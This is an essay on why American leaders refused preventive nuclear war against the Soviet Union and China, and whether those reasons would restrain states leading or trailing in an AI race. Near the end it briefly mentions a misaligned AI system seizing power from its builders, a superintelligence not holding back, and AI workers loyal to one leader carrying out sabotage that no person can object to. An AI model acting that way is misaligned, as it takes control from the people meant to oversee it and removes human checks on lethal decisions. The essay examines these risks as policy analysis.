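| Military cost | Interest in a strike rises and falls with its price and its chance of success |
| Eisenhower's strategy | Restraint comes from careful review and confidence in the long run |
| Fear of any nuclear war | Refusal hardens with the hydrogen bomb and extends to small wars |
| A moral norm | Leaders refuse even a cheap strike |
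| Irreversible decline | Leaders strike only if they expect to lose their overall strength |
| Secret arming | The danger is greatest when nobody can tell what the rival is building |

### Truman during the monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 Truman could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking atomic retaliation. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat.

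Truman also rejected preventive war, which poses a problem for explanations that centre on Eisenhower. He did so before there were hydrogen bombs and before Project Solarium. Bowie, Immerman and Craig could still be right about Eisenhower's own motives, but the United States did not need those motives to refuse.

Fear for American cities cannot explain Truman's restraint either. The military risk to Western Europe can, because atomic bombs alone would not have kept the Soviet army out, and a war that left American cities unharmed could still have been a disaster there.

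Silverstone wrote that Truman rejected preventive war "on purely normative grounds", but "purely" goes too far. Truman's public reasons were moral, and NSC 68 also gave him practical ones. Because both were reasons to reject preventive war, we can't tell from his case whether either kind would have been enough on its own.

If Debs and Monteiro are right about secrecy, the years of the American nuclear monopoly should have been dangerous, because the Soviet Union was building its bomb in secret. Yet the United States did not attack. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that attacking on suspicion makes sense only when a war would do the attacker less harm than the shift in power it prevents, and that a war against the Soviet army would have done more. But then the expected harm of fighting that army explains most of the American decision not to attack.

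### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

China in the early 1960s is a better test of the moral explanation because a strike there looked much less dangerous. China had no nuclear weapons, could not reach the United States, and had quarrelled with its Soviet ally. Its nuclear program seemed to depend on only a few plants. Bombing them would have come closer to Eisenhower's "quick police action" than anything his own officers had proposed.

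President John F. Kennedy considered preventive action against China's nuclear program. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the director of central intelligence that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that the administration sought Soviet cooperation, commissioned military plans and discussed sabotage with the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan. These records do not support Bundy's later claim that the discussions were "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

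Some of the people involved had changed sides since the 1950s. Paul Nitze, whose group had rejected preventive war in 1950, was at the Defense Department in February 1963 when he asked the Joint Chiefs how "persuasion, pressure, or coercion" might make China sign a nuclear test ban. The Chiefs listed measures from propaganda and blockade to air attacks and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in the covering memorandum, which he signed as acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, the former head of Strategic Air Command, called the use of overt military force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and that the United States would risk retaliation and a wider war if it acted alone. Soviet support, he thought, could decide whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

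Kennedy therefore sought Soviet cooperation. On 10 June 1963, in a speech that Bacevich quotes in *Tailors to the Emperor*, he said that the United States, "as the world knows, will never start a war". Five weeks later he instructed his envoy Averell Harriman to explore the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's "willingness either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent China's nuclear development. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because whoever lacked such weapons "shouted the loudest".

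The planning continued anyway. On 31 July the Defense Department asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese plants with conventional weapons. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed sending commandos with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the plant at Baotou without being shot down. He did not want another operation "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals", like the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs finished their air plan in December, a few weeks after Kennedy's assassination. It needed so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack instead. Burr and Richelson think others ignored this suggestion.

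Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to weaken the case for attacking. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. China would remain exposed to a far stronger American force and would probably stay cautious. In April 1964 he finished a study of a possible attack. He judged that an attack would perhaps delay China's bomb by four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground, behind better air defences. The attack might also miss important targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson did see benefits, since destroying the plants would remove the immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb.

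George Rathjens, an arms control official, later objected that Johnson had understated the danger, because the United States would suffer far more than China from losing two or three of its largest cities. Bundy also thought the State Department had played down the political consequences. But on 15 September 1964 he and the other senior advisers agreed that letting China test a bomb was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the options of attacking if the United States and China were already fighting and of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. President Lyndon Johnson approved. The Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss joint action, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

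The test showed how poor the targeting information had been. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and thought the suspected reactor at Baotou could not supply enough plutonium before 1965. China instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. A successful commando raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

### What the comparisons favour

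The Chinese case supports Trachtenberg's argument about the temptation of preventive war. Kennedy publicly renounced starting wars while privately exploring how to destroy China's nuclear plants. His questions were mainly about whether an attack would work and who would join in, which counts against the idea that a moral norm alone would have stopped a low-risk strike.

The norm still had some force, though. In October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers were considering an attack on the Soviet missile bases in Cuba, his brother Robert called the idea "Pearl Harbor in reverse" and said, "For 175 years we have not been that kind of country." In 1963, the administration also kept looking for a partner in an attack or a way to hide its own role. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, remembered the president wishing for "an anonymous airplane". The wish for secrecy suggests that leaders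 saw something wrong with an open attack, although fear of retaliation could also explain it.

Silverstone's own opinion research also supports this. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (Carnegie Council, 2005) reports that 76 percent of Americans in a November 2003 survey agreed that their country should not attack states that posed no imminent threat. When the questions specified that another country was developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50 percent supported using force and 43 percent opposed it. A survey taken two years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is weak evidence about the 1950s, and Silverstone argues that the norm against preventive war had faded by the early 1990s. But Kennedy in 1963 seems to have resembled these respondents. He accepted the rule in general but considered an exception for a particular country.

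The decision not to attack in 1964 depended mostly on practical judgements that an attack would not solve the problem for long and that the problem was smaller than Kennedy had feared. The approaching presidential election gave Lyndon Johnson another reason to avoid a confrontation. Careful review of the kind Bowie and Immerman admired in Eisenhower's government also helped, since Kennedy had called a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had analysed what it would change. This partly fits Debs and Monteiro's emphasis on uncertainty. Americans knew that China was arming, but they were most interested in attacking when they knew least about how far it had got and what it would do with the bomb.

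The best-supported explanations for Eisenhower's refusal are the military losses he expected from a war and his confidence in deterrence. His moral beliefs reinforced these reasons, but they probably would not have been enough if a strike had looked safe, decisive and necessary.

### What the peaceful outcome proves

Eisenhower and Dulles got the future they had hoped for. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a general war, and the Soviet state dissolved in December 1991, 37 years after the National Security Council discussed NSC 5440. They may have been right to wait, but the outcome is weaker evidence for this than it appears.

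It is hard to establish why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war. Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, calls explaining such a non-event "a methodological nightmare". Deterrence is a plausible cause of the long peace, but there are other credible explanations, and nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare them. The United States also did more than rely on deterrence. According to *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article from 2019, American governments kept trying to escape their vulnerability by building more accurate weapons, tracking Soviet submarines and investing in missile defence. The peace was therefore not a clean test of Eisenhower's patient policy.

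The other difficulty is that people can take a large risk and be lucky. Suppose the chance of a general war had been 2 percent a year. The chance of getting through the 37 years from 1954 to 1991 without one would have been 0.98^37, or about 47 percent. If the risk had been only 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 96 percent. Someone who in 1954 thought these two levels of risk equally likely should, by 1991, have thought the lower one about twice as likely as the higher. That would still have left about a one in three chance that the risk of war over the whole period had been 53 percent.

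These numbers are invented, and the real danger was concentrated in a few crises. But a risk of 2 percent a year adds up to a 53 percent chance of war over the period, and peace was possible at that risk as well as at a tiny one. In the worked example of a strike with an even chance of success, the threshold was a 25 percent chance of war, counting only American deaths. The fact that war didn't happen cannot show whether the risk was above or below that threshold.

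The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the main reason to take the higher figures seriously. Khrushchev had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy blockaded the island while his advisers debated an air strike and an invasion. On 27 October American destroyers tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface with practice depth charges, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account from the crew, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing before other officers calmed him down. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even.

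An advocate of striking in 1954 could argue that early action would have removed exactly this kind of danger. Gavin points out that the missile crisis could not have occurred in a world without nuclear weapons, and that the crises over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 also had nuclear causes. He finds it frightening to read the records of those crises and of a tense period in 1983 that included the NATO exercise Able Archer.

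However, near misses are ambiguous evidence. The submarine did not fire, which could mean that the world was lucky or that officers on both sides had strong reasons to hold back. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962 and that fear of nuclear weapons has grown out of proportion to the danger. Even on this view, there was a real threat in 1962, eight years after Eisenhower's government rejected preventive war.

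Checking the forecasts that people made at the time is more useful. Radford predicted a showdown by 1959 or 1960, and he was nearly right about the date, since Khrushchev gave the Western powers an ultimatum over Berlin in November 1958. He was wrong to think that fear would no longer deter Moscow from a general war. The Air Force planners of 1953 expected a "militarily unmanageable" position, but the United States managed it for decades. Eisenhower's worst fear, that a long arms race would turn the country into a dictatorship, did not come true either. Dulles was right that China would become more independent of Moscow. These results favour waiting, although its supporters could not have been sure of any of them in 1954.

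### What a strike would have led to

The results of a strike are even harder to judge, because the United States never carried one out. The Soviet government might have collapsed within days. Its army might instead have occupied much of Western Europe, or the survivors might have spent twenty years preparing for revenge. Planners also did not account for some dangers, such as the possibility that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the war, which scientists began to study in earnest only in the 1980s.

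Silverstone (2019), in *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War*, argued that in the vast majority of past preventive wars, the attacker created the greater danger it had hoped to avoid, because the war deepened the rivalry and left its enemy wanting revenge. This is a reason to doubt promises that preventive war would bring lasting safety. But none of those earlier wars began with the nuclear destruction of a great power, so the pattern might not have held.

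The refusal is therefore easier to defend by what Eisenhower knew at the time than by the Soviet collapse in 1991. His own analysts estimated that a strike in 1955 would kill tens of millions of people almost at once, and the war it was meant to prevent might never have come. Waiting gave up the chance to strike while the Soviet Union could do little damage to American cities, but it left time for either government to change its mind and for the United States to build forces that could survive an attack.

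China shows what that time could be worth. Robert Johnson thought an attack in 1964 would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years, until about 1969. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, because a nuclear-armed China did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared. Richard Nixon took office in 1969 convinced that China's nuclear potential required a new approach to its government. By that August the Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear plants, and in February 1972 Nixon went to Beijing.

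## Would the same reasons restrain a state that leads in AI?

A state that leads in AI is in a position like that of the United States in 1953 if it expects a rival to catch up and thinks the rival could then do it serious harm. The leader could use force or sabotage to stop the rival while still ahead. Most writers on this subject imagine the United States as the leader and China as the rival, usually in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance at a broad range of tasks.

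Every comparison with AI is uncertain because nobody knows what a rival would gain from AGI. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, or only a more productive economy and somewhat better weapons. American officials in 1953, by contrast, could estimate what a Soviet bomb would do to Chicago, even if they were unsure how many bombs the Soviets had.

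The leading state could openly attack its rival's AI programme and risk a war, or it could quietly sabotage the programme. Eisenhower's reasons are much stronger against an open attack than against sabotage.

| Eisenhower's reason | Open attack | Quiet sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would do terrible damage in return | Carries over while the rival's nuclear forces can survive | Weakens, unless the sabotage starts a war |
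| The rival's capability is hard to destroy | Carries over | Carries over |
| Success would be worth little | Carries over | Weakens, because there is no ruined country to govern |
| Allies would refuse | Carries over | Weakens, because the leader may not need them |
| Law and consent stand in the way | Carries over | Largely fails |
| Time favours patience | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Parity would be tolerable | Carries over for deliberate attacks, fails for accidents | The same |

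### How large are AI leads?

An AI lead is how far one state's best systems are ahead of a rival's, in time or capability. Nobody publishes a direct measurement of the American lead over China. A rough substitute is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models. People can use a closed model only through the company that made it, but anyone can run an open-weight model by downloading its weights, the numbers it learned in training. At the end of 2026, the best closed models were American and the best open-weight ones were Chinese.

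Between January and May 2026, the most capable open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The gap seems wider in hacking, the skill most useful for sabotage. The best open-weight model of October 2026 could hack as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

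The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public ones, perhaps because their developers had prepared for the public tests.

All of this is an imperfect guide to a national lead. American companies may have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the real lead longer. Chinese companies may also keep their best models closed, which would make the lead shorter. Two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one had ten times as many chips to run them on.

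Even so, the AI lead is probably much shorter than the nuclear one. Four years passed between the first American atomic test and the first Soviet one. The Soviet Union then needed most of another decade to build an arsenal that could cripple the United States, because it had to produce the material for each bomb. A rival that trained a dangerously capable AI model could copy it onto all of its suitable chips as soon as training ended, and so use it widely almost at once.

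If a rival lags by six months, it will be able to do in six months what the leader can do now, but by then the leader will probably have moved on. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The average lag had been about three months in October 2025, so it had not shrunk by early 2026. These measurements don't show when the gap will close, whereas the Joint Chiefs in 1954 thought they could name the years in which their advantage would end.

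A state that leads in AI would mostly be protecting a monopoly on each new capability that lasts only a few months. Colonel Sleeper's team spent nine months preparing Project Control before it briefed Air Force commanders, and in 1963 the Joint Chiefs needed more than four months to plan an air attack on China's nuclear plants. A government that started planning only when its models acquired a dangerous new capability might finish after its rival had acquired it too.

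### What could an attack destroy?

Karl Mueller, lead author of *Striking First*, lists an attacker's possible targets in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. The targets include laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people ranging from researchers to investors. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination or threats.

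Data centres are the easiest of these to destroy, since they are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. Losing them would slow the rival's training of new models and reduce the number of copies it could run. If the rival could not make or buy advanced chips, it might take a long time to recover, and chip factories are even harder to replace than data centres.

Finding the right buildings would be harder. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that external signs alone could show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. An attacker might therefore destroy computers that served banks and hospitals and miss the ones it was worried about. American planners made a similar mistake when they focused on China's plant at Baotou instead of the one at Lanzhou.

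Model weights are even harder to eliminate because they are files. The rival could copy them to another site before an attack, or keep copies abroad. Soviet bombs that had already left the plants posed a comparable problem in 1955, but they were limited in number and nobody could duplicate one quickly.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year. It also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model that needs more powerful computers, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Bombing could not remove that capability, and a state that had lost its data centres could use it to retaliate.

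The last target is the few thousand researchers and engineers who know how to build the most advanced systems. An attacker could kill or frighten some of them, but much of what they know is in published papers or shared with colleagues and students. Murdering scientists would also be a more personal crime than breaking machines, and a leading state that did it could expect its own scientists to become targets.

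An attack would therefore delay the rival. Robert Johnson of the State Department judged in 1964 that a delay of four or five years was too short to justify bombing China's nuclear plants. But a state that leads in AI might consider one year enough if it believed that the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, since one year is about two or three times the present gap. Nobody can yet check whether AGI would give such an advantage, and if it would not, a year's delay would be worth very little.

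### Would nuclear weapons still deter the leader?

China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so if the leading state openly attacked either country's AI programme, its own cities could be destroyed in return. Eisenhower's fear of retaliation therefore applies almost unchanged to a large attack. Mueller thinks nuclear forces may do much to discourage attempts to cripple a great power's AI industry with bombs and missiles.

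The leader might, however, use AI to escape retaliation, either by finding and destroying the rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched or by shooting down nearly all that survived. In either case L_now, the loss from striking first, would fall from tens of millions of deaths to far fewer. Eisenhower's main practical reason would then no longer hold, even for open war.

James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is very unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse against the real target. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.999^1000, or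 about 37 percent. These numbers are invented, and backups would improve the odds, but the attacker could not find out whether 99.9 percent was right.

A state that leads in AI could not count on cyberattacks to stop a rival from striking back. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the two researchers' interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, testing a cyberattack on a nuclear command network would itself risk an accidental nuclear war. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if their command networks fail.

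The summary also notes that an attack could be 95 percent effective and still be a disaster. If a country had 600 warheads, 30 would survive. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had reached much the same conclusion about Soviet bombers in 1955. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, says that even an attempt to block missile launchers with tiny AI-guided drones might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

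A worried rival would also have time to adapt. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move launchers at random. Fearon cites a colleague's suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. A rival facing a near-perfect missile defence could instead smuggle bombs into the leader's cities, which the Special Evaluation Subcommittee worried about in 1953.

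The best reply to Fearon is Pimpale's argument, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that an attacker with much better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. Pimpale estimates that such an attacker might be able to disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Submarines are a good example because navies expect to use them for decades. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve American submarines now planned had gone on its first patrol.

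But the attacker would have to manufacture the new sensors, put them in the sea and train people to use them, and the rival might notice. Two to five years is also far longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed in 2026 measurements, so Pimpale's scenario requires the lead to become much larger or last much longer. For now, the threat of retaliation should still deter an open attack. It would become a less reliable deterrent if one state's AI research accelerated while its rival's did not.

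A leader could also be wrong about what AI can do. Mueller points out that decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe about its capabilities, whether or not the belief is true. Eisenhower received annual studies of how many Americans would die in a war, and the estimates grew steadily worse. If a president's advisers or AI systems reported a 98 percent chance of disarming the enemy, the president would have no past cases to check that number against.

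### Could sabotage be a quick police action?

Eisenhower told reporters in August 1954 that preventive war had become impossible, meaning that nobody could keep a nuclear war quick and small. Sabotage of an AI programme might be both quick and small. Hackers could corrupt the training of a new model, damage a data centre's cooling system or cut its power, perhaps without killing anyone. Eisenhower's argument that war would ruin cities does not apply to such an attack.

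In the break-even calculation for the nuclear example, a strike that killed 10 million people was worthwhile only if the chance of a later war was above 25 percent. Suppose instead that the attack is sabotage that kills 1,000 people. If it still has an even chance of removing the danger for good, and the later war would still kill 80 million, the threshold falls to 1,000 / (0.5 × 80 million), or one chance in 40,000. A government that followed this calculation would attack even if it thought a later war very unlikely.

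Two of the assumptions are too generous, however. Sabotage could start a war, and its expected deaths must include that possibility. Let e be the chance that it does, and suppose that this war would be as deadly as the later one. L_now is then roughly e × L_later. The number of deaths cancels out, and the attack lowers the expected loss only if

q > e / s

As before, q is the chance of disaster if the leader waits, and s is the chance that the attack removes the danger for good. s is probably below one half, because model weights and skills would survive the attack. The table gives the lowest q that would justify sabotage.

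| Chance that sabotage starts a war | 50% chance of lasting success | 10% chance of lasting success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 2% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% |

With a 2 percent risk of war and a 10 percent chance of lasting success, sabotage needs nearly as strong a case as the nuclear strike did. If the risk of war rises to 10 percent, sabotage can never be worthwhile. Eisenhower's practical argument therefore still applies to sabotage that is likely to escalate or unlikely to work, but not to sabotage that is safe and effective. Officials who want to act will be tempted to believe that their own plan is safe and effective.

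Advocates of sabotage could cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone or starting a war. But Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium. A saboteur who wanted lasting results would have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time.

Mueller expects that an attack on an AI programme would have little chance of drawing a nuclear response if it stayed below some threshold, but that neither side is likely to know exactly where that threshold is. Hidden attacks are hard to trace, which lowers the immediate risk to the attacker. But a government that could not tell who had attacked it might blame the wrong country, or treat an ordinary equipment failure as an act of war.

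The leader also has reason to be cautious because it probably has more data centres to lose. The Soviet Union could not have answered an atomic attack by disabling American bombs, but a rival in AI could answer sabotage with sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. This resembles the protection of American bombers in the 1950s, which made waiting safer. However, resilience would also make the leader less vulnerable to retaliation if it chose to attack.

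### Bostrom and the nuclear monopoly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly as a precedent for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the relevant chapter, describes two ways the United States could have tried to turn its monopoly into lasting control of the world. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and, if necessary, struck first. Or it could have used its position to set up a world government that would prevent anyone else from making the bomb.

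The United States tried a mild version of the second approach. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have handed its nuclear weapons to an international agency, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because the United States and its friends could have outvoted it.

Bostrom was mainly interested in whether a superintelligent AI with a similar advantage would hold back, and he gave several reasons why it might not. Governments dislike staking everything on a gamble, even one with good odds, and the leaders of a country or a movement have to worry that their supporters will split. A single AI system might have neither concern. These differences matter less for a government that uses AI, because people would still make the decisions and still fear losing.

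His third reason applies directly to a government. A nuclear strike in the late 1940s would have done enormous human, moral and political harm. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone. This is a more extreme case than sabotage, but in both cases the prospect of such harm would no longer restrain the state.

The precedent is weaker than it seems, because the United States never had the option that Bostrom describes. The Harmon committee estimated that atomic bombing alone would not have defeated the Soviet Union, so Truman declined a terrible war that he might not have won. The same objection applies to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also cite American behaviour during the atomic monopoly as an example of restraint. No government has yet had an easy and reliable way to disarm its rivals, so nobody knows whether a government that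 had one would refuse to use it.

### Who would have to agree?

The United States needed its allies in the 1950s for their airfields, and in AI it needs them for chips. Factories in Taiwan use Dutch machines to make most of the world's most advanced processors. Taiwan is as exposed to China as West Germany was to the Soviet army, and if an open American attack on Chinese data centres led to war, it would probably be one of the first places to suffer. Taiwan would have the same reason to object as the British had in 1954, and the United States could lose the chips on which its lead depended.

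Quiet sabotage needs no foreign airfields, so allied governments might learn of it only afterwards. They could still punish the leading state by ending cooperation, but they could not stop the attack by withholding consent. Much of the restraint that Dulles described would therefore disappear.

American law has also restrained covert action less than open war. Eisenhower believed that a surprise attack would require a secret declaration of war by Congress, which he considered impossible. But he did not ask Congress to declare war before the CIA helped overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala. Presidents have long treated covert action as something they can order themselves, under looser rules. International law is somewhat stricter, because serious sabotage of another state may be an unlawful use of force even if nobody admits to it. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal,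 but a preventive one usually is not.

Haste could weaken legal limits further. RAND ran a series of exercises in which participants had to advise the American government after someone had developed AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Discussions of an invented crisis are weak evidence about real decisions. Still, Eisenhower's procedures included meetings that gave Ridgway, Dulles and Humphrey several chances to object, and a government that thought it had only a few months might not hold such meetings.

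AI could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs. A preventive war in 1954 would have required thousands of officers and airmen to carry out the order. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that heads of state or the leaders of AI projects could create AI workers loyal to one person. If such systems planned and carried out the sabotage, there might be no one in Ridgway's position to object.

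Dulles's reported principle, that no man may decide on the deaths of tens of millions, does not cover sabotage that kills a few people or none. Ridgway's objection would still apply, because he thought starting a war was contrary to the country's principles whatever it achieved. But a public that would find a nuclear surprise attack abhorrent might easily forgive the sabotage of a data centre, so anyone making Ridgway's argument about AI could expect less support.

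### Would the leader need to attack at all?

Eisenhower asked his officers what they would do with Russia after they had destroyed it. Sabotage avoids that question, because the rival would still have a government and working cities. But it would also still have its nuclear weapons and engineers, and it would have a new grievance. The leading state would have delayed its rival and would then have to decide how to use the time.

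If the leading state used its time ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would face a problem like the one Eisenhower raised, because it would have to govern, or permanently supervise, countries that had not accepted its rule. Fearon argues that if AGI really gave its owner almost unlimited power, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Eisenhower similarly feared for freedom at home after an American victory.

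Some people think a state that leads in AI could get what it wanted without attacking. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the possibility that advanced AI will speed up economic growth enough to shift the balance of power towards the country that built it. The leading state would then only have to outgrow its rivals. If it and a rival started with economies of equal size, and its own grew by 30 percent a year while the rival's grew by 5 percent, its economy would be more than eight times as large after ten years. Waiting would be the better policy, for much the same reason Dale Copeland gave for American restraint in the 1950s, which was that the United States expected to stay strong.

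Growth on that scale may never happen, and even if it did, it might not give the leader much control over a nuclear-armed state. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion. This limits both what the leader could gain by outgrowing a rival and what it could lose if the rival outgrew it.

Whether time favours the leader depends on how AI develops. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on. If this happened first in the leading country, a lead of a few months could become enormous, and the leader would have no need to attack. If rivals could keep copying new methods within months, the leader would quickly lose each advantage, but an attack would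 not change that for long.

The temptation is strongest between these two cases, when the leader believes that its lead will be decisive if it lasts another year but fears that it won't last that long. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests that a country with AGI might launch a war of conquest before its rivals had AGI too. Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND later published. They concluded that war was unlikely in all three, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

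That finding is a reason to doubt that a leading state would be relaxed. A state that already had AGI would know more than its rivals about what the technology could do, and it would have better tools for an attack and something valuable to protect. The American officers who wanted to act against the Soviet Union in 1953 and 1954 were also on the leading side.

### Could the leader live with a rival that caught up?

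The United States lived with nuclear parity for three decades by relying on its ability to retaliate. Air Force planners had feared in 1953 that it would have to rely on Soviet goodwill. If nuclear weapons continue to deter attacks, the leader should be able to live with a rival that has equally good AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point that losing the race would be much less frightening if AGI did not let the winner dominate everyone else, because the loser could still catch up.

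Deterrence can prevent only attacks that someone decides to make. A Soviet nuclear attack would have required such a decision, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophes that advanced AI could cause without one, including a system with the wrong goals seizing power from the people who built it. The leading state's threat to retaliate could not prevent an accident in its rival's laboratory, and the harm might spread beyond the rival's borders. Fearon is more worried that individuals and small groups will use AI to make biological weapons. In that case, there may be no country to retaliate against.

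These dangers make parity in AI harder to accept than nuclear parity, but they add little to the case for attacking. The leader's own systems could also go wrong, particularly if the leader rushed to finish before its rival recovered. Terrorists could use any publicly released model. Attacking one state would remove only one source of danger, and it would make that state less willing to help with the others.

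Eisenhower's Planning Board wrote in 1954 that only an agreement or a large war could stop Soviet nuclear power from growing. The AI counterpart of arms control would be an agreed limit on how capable systems may become, or on the computing power countries may use to train them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the geopolitical race towards AGI as a series of mathematical games to predict what the players will most likely do in each. It then adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, systems with the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous AI. These risks could lead the players to cooperate to limit that spread.

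Checking such an agreement would be difficult. Soviet leaders refused to let inspectors see their military sites, but a missile base could at least be distinguished from a car factory. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look into both a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to be recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware.

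Brundage is more hopeful about monitoring the largest systems. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and few companies make the best ones, so inspectors could ask each country to account for its use of computing power and try to keep the amount left unexplained small. Negotiators would probably need years to work out such a system, as they did for nuclear weapons. Brundage would also allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases, against a state that had broken known safety rules and created an imminent danger. This is narrower than a right to attack any state that catches up, though the coalition would still have to trust its own evidence.

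## Would they restrain a state that is falling behind in AI?

In 1954 the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union and considered preventive war because it feared losing its advantage. In many accounts of a race to advanced AI, however, the state that is behind has the best reason to act early. It fears that its rival will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Writers usually assume that China is behind and the United States is ahead. In an essay for IAPS, Oscar Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

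A state that is falling behind in AI could lose more by waiting than the United States could in the 1950s. Soviet bombs endangered American cities, but the United States kept its own bombs and could still deter an attack. If a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage in AI, the trailing state would lose its deterrent and depend on the rival's goodwill. Copeland linked major wars to deep, irreversible decline, which fits a state that is losing an AI race better than it fits the United States in 1954.

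The trailing state would also have less power to act, since its target would have better AI. But a weaker state can still attack. Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941, partly because it expected its own position to get worse. Japan did not, however, have to fear nuclear retaliation.

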